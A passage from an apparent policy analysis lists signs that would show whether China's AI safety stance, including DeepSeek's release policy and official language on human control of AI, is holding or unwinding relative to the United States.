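- Chinese officials support such a decision, or require one, although it slows the spread of Chinese AI abroad.
- A Chinese model takes a clear lead, and Beijing goes on warning about loss of control and finishes its compulsory standard for agents.

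These would suggest that it is unwinding:

- A Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that matches the closed frontier in a dangerous area, without reporting tests, and regulators do nothing.
- DeepSeek loosens its policy just before an L3 model is ready.
- Official texts drop the language about human control once Chinese models lead.

If China retreated in this way while American policy stayed as it was, both countries would be dropping safety. If Washington adopted frontier rules as China retreated, the two would be returning to their 2023 roles. If companies in both countries started to withhold dangerous models and publish comparable tests, that would suggest a common turn towards safety.

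Some events would not be evidence either way: a company keeping a model closed without giving a reason, a scientist repeating that development comes first, or the gap moving by a month or two on some benchmark. DeepSeek's policy will also be weak evidence until one of its models reaches the third level. If American companies pulled far ahead again, continued Chinese caution would not settle the question, because China would still be the side with less to lose.
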